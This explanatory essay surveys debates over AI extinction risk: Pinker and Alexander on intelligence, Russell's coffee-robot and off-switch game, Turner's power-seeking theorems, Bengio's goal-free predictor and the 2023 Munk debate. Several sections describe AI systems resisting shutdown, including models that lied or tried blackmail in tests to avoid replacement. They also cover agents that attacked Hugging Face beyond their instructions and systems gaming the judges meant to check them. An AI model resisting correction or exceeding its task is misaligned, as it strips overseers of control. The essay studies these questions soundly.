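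A forecaster's most likely year can also come well before their median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach one half until 2030. If the event doesn't happen in 2027, that is an outcome the forecaster had given an 80% chance.

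Pinker also attacked the probability estimates. Alexander had put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which Pinker observed was higher than the odds of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He called such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice that awards points to both men. Carlsmith had admitted much the same about his own estimate. But anyone who calls a scenario preposterous is also giving it a very low probability, and has no better record of past cases to base it on.

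Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether AI's dependence on people keeps people safe. Robbins reports that Pinker thinks people are protected because they supply the chips and electricity AI runs on, while Alexander expects them to hand over control of both. Pinker is right that an AI that killed everybody today would stop working when the power stations did. But in "AI 2027" the AI waits until it has its own factories and solar panels. So dependence on people gives an AI a reason to wait, and it protects people only as long as they control the power stations and chip factories.

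Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. They agree less about a ban than about the other two points, since Alexander sees only two good futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. Alexander also takes seriously the possibility that an AI could suffer, while Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved".

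Alexander does not seem to have answered the November essay by early December. Pinker continued to argue his side on the sceptic Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode titled *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer 2026). The topics included whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means.

### Does "smarter" have a general meaning?

In the satire, Robbins asks of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?", which is the main question the letters left open. Alexander answered that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, a finding Pinker himself has defended in print. Psychologists call the factor that sums up this pattern *g*. Alexander cited similar patterns in rats, birds and primates. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared primate species on several behaviours, such as using tools and deceiving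 others, and found that species that scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. Alexander argued that AI systems show the pattern too, since the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each.

But *g* doesn't show that intelligence is one thing. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many separate abilities can produce the same pattern. Suppose a mind has 100 small abilities, which vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will then have about 25 abilities in common. Those 25 are half of what determines a person's score on each test, so the correlation between the tests is about 0.5. Every test will correlate with every other, and a statistician will find a general factor even though the mind has only 100 separate abilities.

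Pinker can therefore accept *g* and still hold that intelligence consists of many mechanisms. This only slightly weakens Alexander's argument, because if a new model improves on most of the 100 abilities, its scores go up on nearly every test, and it makes sense to call it smarter. Whether a system has an ability called general intelligence matters less than whether its many abilities improve together.

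AI's abilities have improved together so far because each generation of models has had more data, more computing power and better training than the last, and these help with almost everything. Similarly, a country that grows richer usually gets both better roads and better hospitals. Alexander therefore has grounds to expect GPT-9 to beat GPT-6 at most things, provided that companies keep spending. He has less reason to expect this of skills that depend on information nobody has collected, and Pinker's point about observation and experiment is strongest there.

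This argument influenced at least one person, the writer Richard Hanania. He had published an essay on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each increase in intelligence adds less to what someone can achieve. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he published the emails with Pinker that followed and wrote that talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit".

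### Pinker's forecasts about language models

Pinker's doubts about general intelligence led him to underestimate language models. Alexander collected three of his statements. The first two rows of the table follow Alexander's description of what Pinker said.

| Year | What Pinker expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent than it was around the time of GPT-2. | Each later GPT model was clearly more capable. |
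| 2022 | Larger models would probably not cure GPT-3's failures, such as not knowing that two trophies and one more make three. | GPT-4 could do such sums, and GPT-5 did harder ones. |
| 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially." | By METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete has since grown exponentially. |

One of Pinker's examples in 2023 was a chatbot that couldn't tell that somebody alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon. He was right about the chatbot, but he was wrong to infer a lasting limit from a silly mistake, as he did more than once.

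Alexander chose the quotations to embarrass an opponent, but Pinker has some answers, since METR mostly measures software tasks and the models' abilities remain uneven. Pinker had asked Aaronson whether engineers would need new mechanisms or only bigger models, and the answer turned out to be mixed. Today's systems are far larger than GPT-3, but companies also train them to work through problems step by step, look things up and run their own programs. That is closer to what Pinker asked for in 2022 than Alexander's list of GPT numbers suggests.

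Alexander's crude picture, in which the next model is better at nearly everything, predicted the past seven years better than Pinker's more careful one, though none of this proves that "smarter" has a general meaning.

### Mitchell against Russell, 2019

Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell in the *New York Times* on 31 October 2019, a few weeks after *Human Compatible* came out, under the title "We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that controls the climate. People ask it to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and it concludes that the way to do this is to get rid of people.

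Mitchell thought this machine made no sense, because it was supposed to surpass humans in general wisdom and social skills yet lacked the common sense to see that nobody wanted that solution. She argued that people could imagine such a machine only by treating intelligence as a separate part that an engineer could enlarge in a computer without changing anything else. In her account, human intelligence is a closely integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and nobody has shown that these can be removed without losing general ability.

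Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" extended the argument. She criticised the tendency to see each success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, quoting the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. She also thought it was a mistake to assume that what is easy for people must be easy for machines.

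The comparison Melanie Mitchell cited, between progress in AI and a monkey climbing a tree to get to the moon, has held up poorly. The same broad approach, with more computing power and better training, took language models from failing to add two and one to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Her second warning, that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, has held up better, since models that can do such mathematics still get easy questions wrong.

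Language models are the best test so far of Mitchell's claim about common sense, and they support part of it. She would have predicted GPT-4o's refusal in Thorstad's cancer experiment. As the model gained general ability by learning from a vast amount of human writing, it also acquired a good idea of what people mean and don't mean. The kind of failure Russell imagined with his climate machine now looks unlikely.

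Mitchell's argument requires more than that, however, because a system can know what people want without wanting it too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did things nobody had asked for. By then developers were first training models to predict human writing and then rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. The first stage teaches a model what people care about, but the second can reward it for something else.

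Mitchell's argument also conflicts with Pinker's, though critics of AI doom often cite the two together. Pinker says that goals are separate from intelligence, so a clever machine need not have a human lust for power. Mitchell says that general intelligence can't be separated from desires and a sense of self. If she is right, the orthogonality thesis is false or at least misleading. That isn't obviously comforting, because a machine with its own desires and a strong sense of self might object to being switched off for much the same reasons a person would. People who fear AI therefore need a different reply to each argument.

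Mitchell went on to argue the sceptical side on stage at the Munk debate in 2023.

### Marcus: doubtful and worried

Marcus has the longest record of doubting that neural networks alone will produce reliable intelligence. His March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that such networks needed to be combined with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI programs. The networks have since improved past the point where he expected them to stall. But like Pinker, he can point out that today's best systems write and run ordinary computer code and check proofs with ordinary software, and he has claimed this as support for his view.

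Gary Marcus worries about AI despite his doubts about its abilities. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Elon Musk, calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. That May he testified beside Sam Altman before a US Senate committee and asked for safety reviews, like those for new medicines, before companies release AI widely. He had argued in his essay "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) that people should worry in the near term about mediocre, unreliable AI that companies have put everywhere anyway.

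If an AI agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, a person who uses it ten times a day may never see one. But if companies run enough copies to take ten million actions a day, there will be about 1,000 serious mistakes a day, and some may involve hospitals or power grids. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so progress in AI lowers this risk, whereas Bostrom thinks progress makes AI more dangerous.

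When Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper in September 2026 that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario. He thought that a constant focus on the end of the world had made it harder to deal with harms that AI is already causing. This resembles Pinker's complaint about fatalism, but Pinker fears that people will give up, whereas Marcus fears that they will attend to the wrong danger.

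Marcus still defended Coxon against false stories about his career, and he thought Coxon's posts were valuable evidence of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, which Coxon could report from experience. But he denied that three years inside those companies made Coxon an authority on whether humanity will survive, a question he considered speculative.

People's views of how capable AI is do not settle how much they worry about it. Aaronson was impressed by AI but not terrified, while Marcus was unimpressed but wanted Congress to act. People's views of AI's capability do affect which rules they should want. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in Anthropic's draft bill, makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable systems. But it would not cover the kind of model Marcus was worried about, a small, unreliable one that millions of people use for medical advice.

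## The 2019 argument among AI researchers over whether machines would seek power

On 26 September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. *Don't Fear the Terminator* made a case against fear of AI similar to the one Mitchell made five weeks later, when she replied to Russell in the *New York Times*. LeCun posted a link on Facebook, and a long argument followed underneath. Russell answered them there, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, also took part. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the thread, which was mostly about claim 4, power-seeking.

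### Horns and elephants

LeCun and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. They saw intelligence as a means to an end, like horns or claws, and held that natural selection gave animals their goals. Because AI systems did not evolve, they argued, these systems need no survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give them.

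LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and they fight only occasionally, when males compete. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They still expected AI to disrupt the economy and thought a third world war might involve armies of superintelligent robots, but under human command.

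This argument is close to Pinker's and has the same gap, because a machine might seek power as a means to another goal. Elliot Olds, the first commenter, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist being switched off because it could earn nothing afterwards. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point directly.

### The coffee robot

Russell, who had made a similar point about survival on Edge in 2014, turned the argument into a model. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, although nobody gave it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

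If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the robot has a 10% chance of being switched off, whether it disables the person depends on how much value it would lose by doing so.

| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.9 |
| Disables the person at no cost | 1 |
| Disables the person at a cost of 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Disables the person at a cost of 0.2 | 0.8 |

The robot gains by disabling the person whenever the penalty for doing so is below 0.1, which is the 0.1 chance of being switched off multiplied by the coffee's value of 1. A penalty large enough to deter the robot in one task may therefore be too small in another. If the coffee were worth 10, the robot would get 9 on average by leaving the person alone and 9.8 by disabling them with a penalty of 0.2.

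Zador asked why switching off the human would be the best plan. A robot that is not all-powerful runs a risk by attacking people, because they may retaliate or build "protector robots". If an attack leads people to destroy a coffee-fetching robot 15% of the time before it gets the coffee, attacking is worth 0.85 and the robot does better to behave. If the risk is only 5%, attacking is worth 0.95 and becomes the better plan. Zador's objection therefore holds for weak robots but not for the ones Russell was worried about, which are good at avoiding retaliation.

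Russell replied sarcastically that two and two would not make four if one of the twos were a three, meaning that Zador had changed the model Russell specified. Zador answered that a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to four, and that killing the human was like choosing 642 and −638, a correct but odd solution. He added that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

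Russell said he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot that nobody could ever switch off. Zador had given a good reason to expect few of the robot's possible plans to involve killing anyone. But a robot that protected itself with a force field would also take control away from people, so Zador's argument gives no reason to think the robot would be more likely to accept being switched off.

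### LeCun's safeguards

LeCun gave five replies to the argument. He said he understood it but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

The first argument was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good argument for giving AI short tasks with a clear end, but it doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market trader or to a system meant to run a company's computer network indefinitely.

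LeCun's second reply was that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective. If disabling the person carries a penalty of 1, the robot gets 0 for doing it and 0.9 for leaving the person alone, so the safeguard works. But designers have to think of every way around the penalty. If it covers the button but not locking the door, the robot can lock the person out and collect the full reward of 1.

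LeCun's third reply was meant for such cases. He thought designers would have to be incompetent not to include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine did something unexpected, much as education and laws correct people's behaviour. Engineers normally fix things this way, but it works only if the machine doesn't block the change. A robot whose only objective is coffee has the same reason to prevent a change to that objective as to prevent being switched off, if the change would mean less coffee.

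LeCun also argued that a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, since a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He expected that a second machine, built only to neutralise a dangerous one, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. That was reasonable for chess programs in 2019, but defending people against an opponent that can choose where to attack is a much less specialised task.

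LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values, though she considered value alignment an open research problem. Russell replied that people built such machines "all the time", whenever they gave a machine a fixed objective.

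LeCun then offered Facebook as an example of how people correct mistakes. The company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and about two years before the debate it had stopped using the time people spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point. He argued that Facebook's software was not very intelligent but was powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and that the company had given it the wrong objective.

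Facebook noticed a bad objective and replaced it, as LeCun expected, but only after applying it to a huge number of people, as Russell feared. The software could not resist the change, so the example doesn't show what would happen with a machine that could.

LeCun also claimed that an existential threat has to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it. People created companies to maximise profit, and fossil-fuel companies saw global warming coming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun considered this a problem of law and economics. He thought machines would be easier to control than companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly but can influence people only through rewards and punishments. Engineers do have this advantage, but it helps only if they know what to change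 and do it in time.

His strongest argument for waiting was that AI in 2019 was hardly autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without pursuing the objective any further. He thought that until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". His description of the technology was fair at the time but was out of date within seven years, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

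Safety researchers who read the thread noticed that LeCun's remedies resembled their own research on AI with limited tasks, AI that accepts correction, and AI that monitors other AI. Both sides wanted safeguards, but LeCun expected people to find them by trial and error as the technology developed, while Russell wanted a theory first, because trial and error is dangerous if a single error could be fatal.

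### Bengio's attempts at common ground

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, then twice tried to state what they disagreed about. In his summary, LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid to build machines with an instinct for dominance. Russell answered that dangerous behaviour could arise without that instinct, from an objective that did not quite match what people wanted. Bengio thought the main question was whether people could fix such mismatches. He suspected LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not.

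If failure meant extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to an expected 7.7 million deaths among the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. That is reason enough to spend money on the problem even if LeCun's optimism was justified. But the 0.1% was only Bengio's guess. Russell gave no figure, though he saw "no hope" of working out the right objective in advance and building it into a machine.

Bengio also warned that even if safe designs existed, one greedy or foolish person might release an unsafe system, a danger the others had mostly ignored. He therefore wanted to prevent any person, company or AI from gaining too much power.

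When Bengio suggested that an AI might outwit people's attempts to set its objective, LeCun proposed using a similarly powerful AI to set it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio, who knew the method well, was not reassured. If the discriminator stays fixed, the first program tends to find one image that the discriminator rates as real and produce it repeatedly. An AI could similarly learn to satisfy the system judging it without doing what people wanted.

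Near the end LeCun listed four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- People must therefore be able to update a machine's objective.
- They must update it whenever bad effects emerge.
- They should have an easy way to train small parts of it, much as parents teach children.

He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that people could not change. This described the dispute better than his remark about brakes, because it placed the disagreement in claim 5, failure to correct.

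### A robot that isn't sure

Bengio liked Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Russell and three colleagues had already studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They modelled a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever the person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. They proved that if the person always stops bad plans and never stops good ones, the robot has nothing to gain by disabling the switch.

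This reverses the answer for the coffee robot. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the coffee is good for its owner, which is worth 1, and a 10% chance that it would make her ill, which is worth −5. Letting her decide is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, while disabling the switch is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The robot should now let her switch it off, even though the chance that she will do so is still 10%.

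The reason the robot might shut down matters. If the 10% came from random power cuts, the robot would get 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 by doing nothing and 0.4 by preventing them. It would have no reason to accept a power cut, which contains no information about whether the coffee is a good idea.

People also make mistakes. The last column of the table is for an owner who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the coffee is good or bad for her.

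| Robot's confidence that the coffee is good | Disables the switch | Leaves it, owner never errs | Leaves it, owner errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The bottom row, where the owner makes mistakes, is Russell's original robot. A robot that is 90% confident still does better by leaving the switch alone, but one that is 99% confident does better by disabling it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. So uncertainty keeps a machine under control only while it can still learn something from people's decisions, and a system that knows much more than its owners might give their decisions as little weight as a toddler's.

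Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of a penalty for disabling the off switch to future work. In the 99% row, a penalty of 0.06 would be enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch. LeCun's safeguard terms and Russell's uncertainty can therefore work together, although the two men argued as if people had to choose between them.

### Turner's theorem

The coffee robot has only one goal, so a critic can fairly ask whether other goals would lead to the same behaviour. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, was already working on a general answer. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cited LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that such fears come from treating machines as if they were human, then looked for a tendency to seek power in the mathematics of making the best choice.

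A hypothetical robot can either let people shut it down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. Its goal gives each of these four outcomes a score, and the robot picks the one with the highest score. If the scores are drawn at random, each outcome is equally likely to score highest, so shutting down is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for three quarters. With 99 places to settle, staying on would be best for 99% of goals.

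The result holds even if goals aren't drawn at random. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a score of 9, the kitchen 5, the hall 3 and the garden 1. Swapping the 9 with each of the other scores in turn gives three goals for which staying on is best. Every goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts like these, so goals that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown three to one. Turner and colleagues proved much more general versions, which apply to many environments where someone can shut the agent down.

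"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", first posted in 2019, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, it measures power by the best result an agent can get from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the best available score averages 1/2 when the agent has one possible outcome, 2/3 when it can choose between two and 3/4 when it can choose among three. An agent seeks power when it moves to a position with a higher average.

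This definition covers much milder behaviour than the word suggests. It includes a robot that stays on and sits in the garden, even though such a robot threatens nobody. David Thorstad examines such results in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and doubts they establish that AI would permanently disempower humanity.

The theorem is still a good answer to the claim that fear of power-seeking must come from imagining machines as people, because the robot in the example has no human traits. But designers don't draw goals at random. If they chose only goals that favoured shutdown, the robot would shut down, and Turner and colleagues note that the measure of power changes with the goals one considers likely. The tendency also disappears if the agent cares only about its next step, which gives some support to LeCun's point that a robot with a short task has little reason to protect itself.

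### Turner's second thoughts

Turner had not finished the theorem when the thread appeared, and he wished his work had been months further along. In a December 2020 review, he called the thread badly confused. He thought the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best way to achieve the kinds of goals people might give a machine, or that training would produce a machine that seeks power.

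Turner found a logical mistake in LeCun and Zador's article. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can. But he thought they were right to ask why people, who choose the objective, would have to choose one that rewards seeking power. At first he scorned LeCun's remark in the thread that orangutans show how weak such sub-goals are. After a reader defended it, he accepted a related point, that if some intelligent animals don't seek dominance, such minds are possible, and engineers will be trying to build them.

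Turner did not think that anyone in the thread had significantly changed their mind. He did change his own mind about how to use the theorem, which describes an agent that always takes the best action for a given reward. He came to think that this was a misleading picture of trained AI. Developers use rewards to adjust a system's behaviour, but the system need not have the reward as its goal. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to sit without planning to get as many biscuits as possible.

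According to a cautionary footnote in a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that rewards reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning, but untrue in some other cases. Turner also told a critic that ignoring similar advice had been a serious error.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, removed the assumption that the agent behaves perfectly. The result covers many procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a setting, including some that try a few plans at random and pick the best. For most settings, these procedures still tend to keep their options open. Turner thought this version was more relevant to real systems, but a developer's training process doesn't pick settings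 at random. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about alignment and worried mostly about people misusing AI.

### Should AI have goals?

LeCun and Bengio returned to the subject in February 2026. By then Bengio had become one of the most prominent researchers warning about AI and was trying to build a system with no goals of its own. LeCun had defended his view in the 2023 Munk debate and had since left Meta, Facebook's parent company, for a start-up called AMI Labs.

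According to LeCun, Bengio said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives and could bias them in dangerous ways. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which LeCun objected that no system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that large language models were "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that could only fulfil the goals people gave them, within safety guardrails that they could not break.

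In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared the system he wants to the laws of physics, which "don't care about you". An accurate simulation of those laws would be trustworthy because it would have no preference about what happened. He also had in mind an idealised scientist who only tries to understand the data and does not plan experiments.

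Bengio has since admitted that he could have explained this idea better. He agreed with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that it was more compatible with agency than people had realised, and said his talks had concentrated on predictors that are not agents. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects developers to build more capable systems on top of an honest predictor, which could also supervise other AI agents.

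Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective", which can mean either what a system is trained to do or a preference about the state of the world. A weather program is trained to make accurate forecasts, but it has no preference about whether it rains. LeCun is right that a system needs an objective in the first sense, and Bengio's system would have one. Bengio wants to avoid objectives in the second sense.

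The two can get mixed up if a forecast changes what happens. Suppose a program earns a reward whenever its prediction comes true. It could predict a bank run and frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which would make the prediction true. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on a meeting in Montreal that month where both men were on the programme, describes how Bengio hopes to prevent this. Training would use only data that already exist, never the consequences of the system's predictions. Developers would also rewrite the data so that every statement was true. "The earth is flat" would become "Author A wrote that the earth is flat", so the system would learn what people say without adopting their beliefs or aims.

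Bengio also proposed a test of whether a predictor is secretly an agent. It compares how likely some goal is to come about when people use the predictor and when they don't. If a company's share price is equally likely to rise either way, the predictor is not pushing it up. A large difference would be suspicious, but testers would have to guess which goals to check, and a useful forecast can also cause a difference by changing what people do.

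LeCun's design needs something like Bengio's predictor, because a robot that must never hurt anyone has to predict which of its actions would hurt someone. The guardrail is only as good as that prediction, and, as Russell objected in 2019, it protects only what the designers included. Bengio's design has the opposite weakness, because companies want systems that get things done and somebody will attach the predictor to a system with goals. The safety of the combined system will then depend on how well the predictor can judge the plans of the system with goals.

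In tests in 2025 and 2026, language models sometimes lied or tried blackmail to avoid being shut down or replaced. Bengio interprets this as early self-preservation and says that AIs now have "goals that we did not put in" (World Economic Forum, 2026). LeCun's account implies that the models are instead copying the people in their training text.

LeCun blamed that summer's real incidents on bad engineering. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called them "totally preventable", saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the closed environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked. And in 2019 LeCun had argued against alarm partly because he expected people capable of building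 such machines to include safeguards.

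## The 2023 Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Bengio continued their Facebook argument on stage at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series on public questions. The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, and the motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it. Mitchell had argued the same side two years earlier, when she debated Stuart Russell on a very similar motion for the series' podcast (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

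The debate followed a spring of public warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published the open letter asking for a six-month pause. At the end of May, Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, replied in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

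Business leaders were divided too. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that 42% of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting in June said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. In Paris that week, LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said they would still run in a data centre with an off switch. The next day, the European Parliament approved its version of the EU's AI rules.

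Governments remained interested in the issue after the debate. On 25 July, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability. In November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety.

### The four cases

Rudyard Griffiths moderated the debate. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements.

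Tegmark opened by describing how the reach of weapons had grown, from rocks to nuclear bombs. LeCun had written on Twitter that engineers would make AI safe by refining it step by step. Tegmark thought this could work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI. He described three routes to disaster, which he had also set out in an interview for The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, as people wiped out species while cutting down forests for money. An AI that obeys its owner might belong to someone like a mass shooter. People might also lose out in competition with AI. Companies with AI managers would beat companies with human ones, and the same would happen with armies and governments, until people no longer controlled anything and nobody needed their work.

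In the third route, people would give their power away, so it does not require claim 4. The other side doubted that AI would always perform better and said that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their abilities, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording. Tegmark's side answered that when machines became stronger than people, workers moved from using their muscles to using their brains, but that a machine better at both would leave them no other kind of work to move to.

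LeCun agreed that current systems could be uncontrollable and proposed to replace them. In his "objective-driven" design, an AI would plan its actions to satisfy a set of objectives, including safety rules. Engineers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved safely, and only then build a smarter one. He also argued that if criminals had powerful AI, the much larger number of good people would have better AI. He pointed out that social media companies already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech, though he acknowledged that attackers sometimes have the advantage.

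The best reply to LeCun came from Bengio, who said that if LeCun was proposing solutions, then "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". Before the debate, LeCun had told Griffiths that he had not built his solution and didn't know if it would work, but a few sentences later he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution. He also trusted people to give up dangerous projects, as they had given up the nuclear-powered cars they considered in the 1950s. But drivers already had petrol cars, and no company feared that a rival would build a nuclear-powered one first.

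LeCun also said that nobody could disprove science-fiction stories about AI wiping out the Earth, but that the risk was tiny. Bengio answered that there was no evidence of a teapot floating between Jupiter and Saturn, but there was clear evidence that AI was improving. LeCun argued that intelligence generally does good, and the other side replied that Hitler would have done more harm if he had been more intelligent.

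Bengio had changed his mind about the danger only that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He argued that the brain is a biological machine, so engineers should be able to match it, and that computers have the advantage of sharing what they learn almost instantly. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous, because it produced quick answers without the slow, deliberate reasoning that people use to check themselves. But many researchers were working on adding such reasoning, and he argued that once they succeeded, somebody would give the machine a harmful goal or one that led it to protect itself.

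Mitchell replied that human intelligence is specialised for human problems and social life, while AI learns only from data that people have produced. She added that researchers had been wrongly predicting superintelligent machines since the 1950s. But Bengio was right that the next improvement would come from reasoning, and within two years companies were selling models trained to reason at length before answering.

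Mitchell argued that all the extinction scenarios were speculation. She knew of no evidence for a malevolent superintelligence. She thought a well-meaning one that misunderstood its instructions was a contradiction because, as she had argued in 2019, a machine smarter than people in every way would have common sense. She told The Hub that only the third scenario, in which people use AI to kill, was plausible. But she thought killers could already find instructions for making weapons online, and that the many layers of modern society would make it hard for them to kill everyone. She compared calls to halt AI to unfounded scares about vaccines.

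Mitchell also thought the news exaggerated what AI did by itself. Reporters had written that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. Mitchell investigated and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in. Her correction was useful in 2023, but it is less reassuring now that AI agents use the internet themselves, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

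The usual answer to Mitchell's point about common sense is that a machine can know what people want without wanting it. A commenter on von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, complained that neither Bengio nor Tegmark gave this answer. Two days later, Bengio gave it in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, writing that even if a dangerous AI understands our wishes, "this doesn't mean that it will do what we want it to do."

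### Which question were they answering?

The motion gave no probability or date, so the speakers could disagree while answering different questions. *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post, quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," and LeCun as calling the risk "negligible". The post rightly concludes that, on a very literal reading, they weren't debating the motion. A risk can be both negligible and above zero. Tegmark's reading made the motion almost impossible to oppose, but few people would call something a threat merely because its probability isn't zero.

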